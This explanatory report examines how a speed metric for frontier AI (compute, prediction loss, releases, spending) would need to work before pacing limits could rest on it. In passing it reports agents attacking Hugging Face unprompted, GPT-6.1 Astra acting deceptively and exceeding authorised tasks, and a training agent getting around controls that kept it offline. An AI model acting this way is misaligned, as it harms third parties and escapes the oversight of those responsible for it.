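# Measuring the pace of AI development: what a speed metric must capture before a limit on compute or training runs can rest on it

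## How frontier models are built and what a limit on their pace would limit

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task on a computer by itself. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2026 many people at these companies, including some of their leaders, argued that the technology was improving faster than the work of making it safe, and that the world needed a way to control its pace. Pace here means how fast the ability of the best AI systems changes, which can be slow even when that ability is high.

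A rule about the pace of AI development has to be based on something that developers, governments and rival companies can all measure. Such a measure is hard to find, partly because models gain abilities at several stages, and a rule that covers one stage can miss the others.

### From chips to customers

To build a frontier model, developers first fill data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which do little except multiply and add numbers very quickly. One such operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, under a stated rule about what counts. As an invented example, if 100,000 chips could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run achieved 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days, the run would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

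In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes progress in AI mainly to growth in computing power. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries along the way, which people with a lot of compute tend to make.

Before a developer commits its largest cluster to a single run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, such as a different mix of data or a new way of rewarding good answers. Pachocki calls the field largely an experimental science, in which even the big training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who started them. In mid-2023, results from an OpenAI research project named RLSlow first made him confident that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. Customers got such a model only later, with o1-preview.

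The first training stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this step an enormous number of times. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

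Post-training is the later training that draws out and shapes what the base model can do. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use the same method to teach conduct, and Pachocki notes that the grader is then usually another AI system, which checks the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution". He also says that scaling up reinforcement learning enabled pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

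A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers, and some of that use is research on the next model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, humans once drove every step of the development cycle, but the company now delegates a growing share of it to AI systems. Taken far enough, this trend would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

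The company then releases the model to customers, either all at once or group by group. Its capabilities can keep rising after release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and that their capabilities depend on this software and the computing power used to run them as well as on the models. It concludes that a rule tied to a model's training compute may soon be out of date. Research, training and serving customers all use large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain, which the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to hold AI development back.

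Calls for a slowdown generally don't apply to the last stage. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful than ChatGPT tomorrow, people could still use it exactly as they do today.

### Who has asked for a limit

A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It drew more than 50,000 signatories, according to *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops frontier models, raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent such a pause.

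The letter that gave pacing its name, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count had risen to 1,324 in the version that the software developer Simon Willison described, and the names included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They wrote that the world currently lacks such tools.

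The signatories asked for mechanisms for future coordination, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi stressed when endorsing the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request contains no figure or unit. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate in Washington might explain it.

It made sense for competitors to appeal to government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI's builders that progress might soon demand a slowdown, and a belief that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nonetheless called on all frontier laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

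Two essays that month went further than the July letter because their writers wanted progress to slow soon. Both essays followed a summer of incidents with autonomous agents. In the most serious one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September. He expects AI to take a growing part in its own development, and he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment (getting a system to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes "voluntary slowdowns" will become common until "shared safety bars" exist, and he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those bars. His essay also contains the best argument against slowing down, which is that defenders will need strong, well-aligned models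 to protect infrastructure from other people's AI. He accepts that need but denies that it excuses racing ahead at all costs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He had seen little sense in earlier proposals to pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if laboratories spent it on alignment. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company; coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked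 AI progress"; and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

### The parts of a limit

A rule based on such phrases needs a quantity, a ceiling on that quantity, and a condition under which a developer may exceed the ceiling. If any of these is missing, the developer cannot know whether it has complied.

An older kind of safety promise has this form. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes pledges that if a model has capability X, the developer will have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until it does. In the paper's main example, the quantity is how much help a model can give a novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. The ceiling is the point at which the model could guide the novice through the whole process. A developer may pass that point once it has ensured that consumers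 can't easily get such help from the model.

The pledge in this example tests only whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, regardless of whether that took one year or five. The people who made the September calls wanted more than this, because they were worried about the time between one threshold and the next.

People already disagree about which quantity to limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, and would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Eli Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research. He makes this case in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written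 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown.

### Pause, ceiling, speed limit, release delay

People use "slow down" for at least four different rules. To distinguish them, let A(t) be the ability of the best model that exists at time t, released or not, and let R(t) be the ability of the best model that customers can use then.

A pause sets a ceiling of zero on a named activity, for a period or until some condition holds. Its effect on A(t) depends on which activity stops, and progress can continue while pretraining is paused. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, while small-scale research in the company continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lifland's group estimated with its forecasting model that the delay pushed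 back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

A ceiling in the narrow sense prohibits ability, A(t), from exceeding a fixed level until the developer meets the condition. Below that level, it does not restrict the pace of development. To enforce the ceiling, an inspector only needs to be able to tell whether a model is above or below that level.

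A speed limit restricts change over time. In its simplest form, the measure A may not rise by more than some amount v in a year, so A(t + 1 year) − A(t) ≤ v. This places much greater demands on the measurement, because a step from 10 to 20 on the scale has to represent as much progress as a step from 50 to 60. Otherwise the same yearly allowance could permit very different amounts of real progress.

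Amodei's second essay proposes what he calls a speed limit, but it works differently. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which still lets staff use the new model for safety and security research. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule therefore limits how often AI can help build better AI, but not how large each improvement can be. Lifland's group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Someone would still need a measure of capability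 to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

A release delay restricts only R(t). If companies must hold each model back for a time d, customers have at any moment what the laboratory had d earlier, so R(t) = A(t − d). If ability rises by 12 points a year on some scale and the delay is three months, customers stay three points behind the laboratory, and after the first three months both curves climb at 12 points a year, as before. Washington has already caused such delays. Fortune reported in July that OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step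 Plan*. A release delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it does nothing about the danger Amodei and Pachocki wrote about, a model that already helps to build its successor inside the company.

### A speed without a unit

Those who favour pacing disagree about what it means. For Amodei, it concerns how fast capabilities improve. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which is in effect a schedule of capability limits. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* treats the use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate. These ideas require measuring different quantities, and a company could comply with a limit on one while breaking a limit on another.

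None of the three calls gave a unit for measuring pace. The closest thing to a measurement was OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, reported the same day Pachocki's essay appeared (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). That figure describes how much work agents do inside one company, and Pachocki did not tie his proposed slowdown to it. He also gave a reason to expect trouble with any score: current training methods generally improve capabilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify.

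The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in September, on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote of pacing that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one first. Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, left a qualified agency to set the values of its capability thresholds. OpenAI proposed a shared measure that month, but the earlier calls to slow down had named no agreed unit of capability for judging how much progress in a year was too much.

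## What a measure of speed must do before a limit can rest on it

### Level, rate and acceleration

Even with an agreed unit, a rule could apply to the level, the rate or the acceleration of the best model's score. The level is the score at a given moment, the rate, or pace, is how much the score rises in a year, and the acceleration is how much the rate changes from one year to the next. The scores below are invented and assume that no rule holds developers back.

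| End of year | Best score (level) | Rise in the year (rate) | Change in the rise (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 135 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 155 | 20 | +5 |
| 5 | 165 | 10 | −10 |

A limit of 150 on the level of the score would have no effect until year 4. A limit on the rate, set at 12 points a year, would take effect in year 3, when the score is still well below 150. In year 5 the score rises by 10 points, which is within the limit on the rate, but the score is above the limit on the level.

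The two ceilings also permit different outcomes. Under the rate ceiling alone, developers could reach 132 in year 3, 144 in year 4 and 156 in year 5. They would still pass 150, about nine months later than without the rule. Under the level ceiling alone, they would stop at 150, but their researchers would keep finding better methods. If the ceiling were lifted at the end of year 5, the score could jump to 165 as soon as someone trained a model with those methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang and add that rivals could steal it in the meantime.

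A rule can combine the two kinds of ceiling. The essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* argues for moving slowly through the "critical windows of capabilities" where work on reducing risk does the most good. In the invented series, that might mean a limit of 12 points a year applied only above 130. On similar grounds, AI Futures Project objects to holding research compute to a constant share throughout, because most of the extra time would come at relatively low levels of capability, where it is worth less.

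A percentage limit on growth allows a larger absolute increase each year. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this allows growth of about 58 per cent a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), and runs could become a million times larger over the thirty years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts actual growth at about fourfold a year. The proposal deliberately leaves open how to measure the growth rate, so nobody could enforce it as written.

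The measured pace of AI development can change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses prediction loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models. Prediction loss measures how badly a base model predicts the next token, on average, in data it has not seen, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. OpenAI would have stayed under a limit of, say, 0.05 a year for more than three years, and then moved at about three times the limit.

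Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on which companies' models are measured. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at scores on a capability index, which combines results on many tests into one number per model. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but the change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, which let it catch up with OpenAI. Each company had sped up once, so the two doublings did not mean that the frontier was moving at four times its original rate.

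Measurement error makes acceleration the hardest of the three to use in a rule. Suppose each score in the table has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The error in a yearly rise is then about 4 points (3 × √2), and the error in the acceleration is about 7 (3 × √6), so an acceleration of 5 would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

### Watching a number and limiting it

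Companies already track several of these measures for their own purposes, but a measure that works well for that can still fail as a limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes common limits based on prediction loss and other measurements. In support of prediction loss, he says that many research teams have put great effort into optimising it and that it still delivers consistent gains in general intelligence. But those teams were trying to lower the loss, and the natural way to do that was to build a better model. Under a limit, a company that wanted to keep going would need its reported loss to stay high while its models improved. Years of honest effort to lower the loss are weak evidence that it would remain a reliable measure if companies tried to keep the reported figure high.

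Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In its original form, the law says that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets to control inflation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) reports that in most cases the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down. The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 work by Strathern.

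Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that under Goodhart's law a statistical regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. The link between training compute and ability may be of this kind. Researchers observed it at companies that had every reason to turn extra compute into ability, but no reason to minimize the counted compute used to reach a given ability. A cap would give those companies a reason to minimize it.

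The harm from targeting a measure depends on how far it can diverge from the true goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large discrepancies are relatively common, make the law more likely to hold. In the weak case, every company would comply with a limit on pace without slowing down. In the strong case, the limit might drive companies towards methods that are harder to monitor.

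### Seven requirements

Heim and Koessler listed six features that make training compute useful to regulators: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is available before training, is open to outside verification and is proportionate to cost. They defended it as a filter for choosing models that deserve closer scrutiny. A limit can stop a training run altogether, so its measure must meet stricter requirements.

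1. It tracks the ability or risk that matters. Otherwise a developer can obey the limit while the danger grows, or have to stop work that endangers nobody. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns of both errors when regulators treat compute as a one-number proxy. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, each imperfectly. If all three correlations were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

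2. It covers every route to progress. Otherwise companies can move their effort to a route that the limit leaves open. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning, a form of post-training, usually added about 1 per cent. They did so even though they cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have become relatively more important.

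3. It compares developers fairly. If two equally able models get different readings, the rule stops one company and lets its rival continue. Prediction loss varies with the training data and with the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. Compute has a similar problem: according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), models that handle different kinds of data, such as text or images, use vastly different amounts of it.

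4. It keeps its meaning over time. Otherwise the limit loosens or tightens without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's essay says that the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to reveal much further progress. Prediction loss has a minimum too, set by the unpredictability of the data, and nobody knows where it lies. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it, so a fixed yearly allowance would permit more and more progress.

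5. Developers and inspectors know it before or during training. If the number arrives only afterwards, the limit cannot prevent the company from making the model. A company can estimate a run's compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. It learns how many people use a model only after release.

6. It is hard to game. Otherwise the reported pace falls and the real pace does not. Larsen and his co-authors give a deliberately silly example. A very capable model could work without ever using the letter Z. If it assigned Z a probability of zero, its measured loss would become infinite the first time a Z appeared in the test data, and the company would look far below any ceiling on ability. Auditors would catch this particular trick, but subtler versions may exist, and a company might change its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that are hard to classify as honest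 or dishonest.

7. Outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. If they can't, rivals have to take each other's word, and no company wants to be the only one that slows down. The UK government has recommended thresholds clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a developer had met them, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports.

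### Where the requirements conflict

The measures available early are often poor guides to risk. Heim and Koessler say there will often be a trade-off between how easily regulators can measure a quantity and how closely it correlates with risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with two examples. Training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a released model can be a good measure of risk but are hard to obtain. The paper also finds no consensus among researchers on whether to use compute thresholds at all.

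Heim and Koessler would use compute to pick out models, then test those models' capabilities to decide what protections they need. The California report also says compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter. This approach is a sensible way to decide whether a company may release a model, but it helps less with pace, because full capability tests need a trained model, and by then the company can already use that model to build the next one.

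The need to check a measure also conflicts with the need for secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the decision partly on safety grounds, arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup might show other companies how to go faster. This argument is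 serious because a measure intended to slow the frontier should not help rivals advance it, but the redactions also leave readers dependent on METR's judgement.

Even with access to a company's private data, a reviewer may be unable to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A rule that stops work at a threshold needs a more definite finding.

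### Five test cases

Five simple cases show how far a measure meets these requirements in practice.

If a developer finds a method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute, a run that needed 10²⁶ FLOP now needs 10²⁵. A ceiling between the two would stop the old run and allow the new one, although both produce equally able models. A measure of the level of ability should therefore show no change yet. But the developer can now put its full budget into the new method, and a measure of pace should register any gain in ability that follows.

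If a developer keeps the same base model but makes it much more capable through better post-training, the measure should rise as much as it would if the same capability had come from a better base model. Thezvi thinks something close to this happened at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025.

If a developer spends an enormous amount of compute on a model that turns out no better than its predecessor, a measure of pace should show no progress, because the frontier has not moved even though the developer's costs and electricity use have risen.

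If a developer trains a model stronger than anything on the market but uses it only in-house, the measure should rise when that use begins. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary disclosures to learn how companies use AI in their own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic covered several unreleased models.

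Suppose a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one, a technique called distillation, and gets close to the stronger model's ability for a small part of the original cost. A measure of the frontier should not change, because the best model in the world is no better than before. A measure applied to each company should show a large jump for the company that used distillation, even though it spent little on training.

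## Model releases and spending as signs of speed

Anyone can track model releases and the largest technology companies' investment without access to a laboratory, but these signs leave out much of what happens inside one.

### What a release date records

A release date records when a company decided to let customers use a model, and that decision depends on more than the model's ability. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was also less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had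 to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Because the company withheld the model over its conduct, outsiders can infer little about its ability from the decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that during that time the company held back a model it had already scheduled for customers and, for a while, stopped training its most capable systems. Someone who knew only the release dates could not tell whether a company had slowed its research or held back a model.

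Commercial considerations also affect when companies announce models. Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model on 28 October, hours before it published disappointing quarterly results. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes the announcement as an attempt to pre-empt the results and counter the perception that Google had fallen behind.

Some releases do not have a single date. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. It began a phased rollout two days later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but did not announce GPT-6 for everyone in ChatGPT until 7 October.

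### What the release record misses

Release records omit models that a company uses only in-house. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that this was an internal research model and not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore had at least two advanced models that month that were unavailable to customers, and outsiders learned of one of them through this incident.

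GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Customers gained access to such a model in November, but OpenAI's researchers may have had one earlier.

A count of model releases does not show how far the frontier moved, because version names have no fixed meaning. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI released at least seven language models in the GPT-6 family: Astra, Sol and Luna as version 6, Sol and Terra as version 6.1, and Astra and Sol as version 6.2. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week after GPT-6 Sol, as having "near-Astra intelligence", so it was, if anything, slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra despite its higher version number.

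A company can also make several releases from one base model by changing the post-training. OpenAI's prediction loss fell only slowly until early 2026, yet in that period the company released o1-mini, o1, o3-pro and GPT-5, each of which ranked first on one capability index when it came out. Much of the improvement probably came after pretraining.

### Counting changes of lead

A stricter count includes only models that beat every earlier one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made such a count with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

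Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of lead, so the number of changes does not show that progress became about seven times faster. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, which scored 150.48 against 150.00. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 was 147.3 to 156.3, so the difference meant very little. GPT-5.5 Pro later beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.4 points, which also counted as one change.

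Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later Epoch table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00, although neither model had changed.

Close competition makes the lead change often, even when progress is slow. The same 12-point rise in the best score over a year could involve twelve changes of lead, if two companies take turns beating each other by one point, or none, if the company already in front makes the whole gain in a single release.

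### Four kinds of spending

"Spending on AI" can mean capital investment in data centres and chips, the cost of a model's final training run, the cost of all research (including small experiments and failed runs), or the cost of serving customers. These can grow at very different rates.

Capital investment is the largest and best-known spending figure. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The Financial Times put the total at $207 billion, up from $113 billion, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald lists the companies' own forecasts for all of 2026 as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, or $720–740 billion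 in total.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so much of this money has little to do with frontier models. Adding the developers' own compute bills to these totals would also count some chips twice, because Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Heavy spending does not guarantee a strong model either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs, and that three of them (Meta, xAI and Google) were not succeeding despite the expense. xAI built two gigantic data centres and then handed one to Anthropic. The essay describes the second quarter of 2026, and Google's chief executive has since claimed that Gemini 4 Carbon put the company back in the lead.

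Anthropic's October prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares, gave a rare view of a frontier developer's costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus to break down the company's spending on compute and infrastructure.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
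| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Serving paying customers (at most) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |

The second row includes the final training runs, but Tom's Hardware had no separate figure for them. Outsiders therefore cannot see the figure that most people mean by a model's training cost.

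### Why dollars do not convert into speed

Spending and computing can grow at different rates because prices vary. Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The company's published ratios imply a bill of about $5.6 billion for the previous quarter, so spending rose by about 77 per cent. If, for illustration, short-term capacity cost twice as much and Anthropic had bought none in the earlier quarter, its computing would have grown by only about a third. Conversely, cheaper or more efficient chips let a company get more computing from the same budget.

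Companies also order capacity long before they use it. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. By its amended filing in November, it had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, of which only $69.8 billion, or 8 per cent, fell due within twelve months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Delays can also change the figures even when plans stay the same. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Investment in autumn 2026 may affect the models of late 2027 or 2028, but it is weak evidence about the models that companies were training that autumn.

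Finally, some of the computing serves users. At Anthropic that share fell from at most 44 per cent to at most 27 per cent in a year, so its research compute grew faster than its total bill. Tom's Hardware reports that the company manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It could move a tenth of them from customers to research without changing the total.

### The price of a fixed capability

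Another public figure is how much it costs to get work of a given quality from AI. To track it, an analyst chooses a score on a test and records the lowest cost at which any model reaches that score at each date. Developers usually charge by the token, so in simplified form

cost per task = price per token × tokens used per task.

The size of a price fall depends on whether it is measured per token or per task, and on which task. GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices were 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). On a test called Agents' Last Exam, the new model scored 5.2 per cent higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures relayed by InfoCity. If both figures are right, and ignoring discounts, the model used almost 60 per cent fewer tokens on that test (0.33 ÷ 0.8 is about 0.41). On a science test, the cost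 fell by only about a third. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

Price per token and cost per task can move in opposite directions. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens per task, each task costs five times as much.

The result also depends on how strictly the analyst holds capability fixed. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's token prices 26 days after Astra began to roll out. That is an 80 per cent fall in price if Sol's "near-Astra" capability counts as the same as Astra's, which customers who need the best model would not accept.

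Prices include profit as well as cost. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. But Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Anthropic could therefore have halved its prices without any technical progress and still covered the cost of serving customers. A falling price means existing abilities are becoming cheaper to use, which helps them spread, but it does not measure how fast the best abilities are improving.

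### The five test cases

The table compares what a good measure of pace should register in each test case with what releases and spending would show.

| Case | What should register | Releases | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better method | Nothing until ability improves, then the gain | An extra release if the company sells a cheaper model of equal ability | No change if the company keeps its budget, even as ability rises |
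| Better post-training | A rise that matches the gain in ability | One release, with no indication of its size | Possibly very little |
| Wasted run | No progress | Nothing, unless the company releases the model anyway | A large rise |
| Model kept in-house | A rise when in-house use begins | Nothing | The cost, but not the result |
| Copied model | No change at the frontier, but a jump for the company that copied | One release and no change of lead | Very little |

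A count of model releases mostly leaves out wasted training runs, because a company has little reason to sell a model that is no better than its last one. But it also leaves out every model kept in-house, and those models worry people most when AI helps to build its successor. Spending includes the cost of in-house models, but a ceiling on spending would stop a company from wasting money and leave it free to improve its methods.

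### Setting bounds

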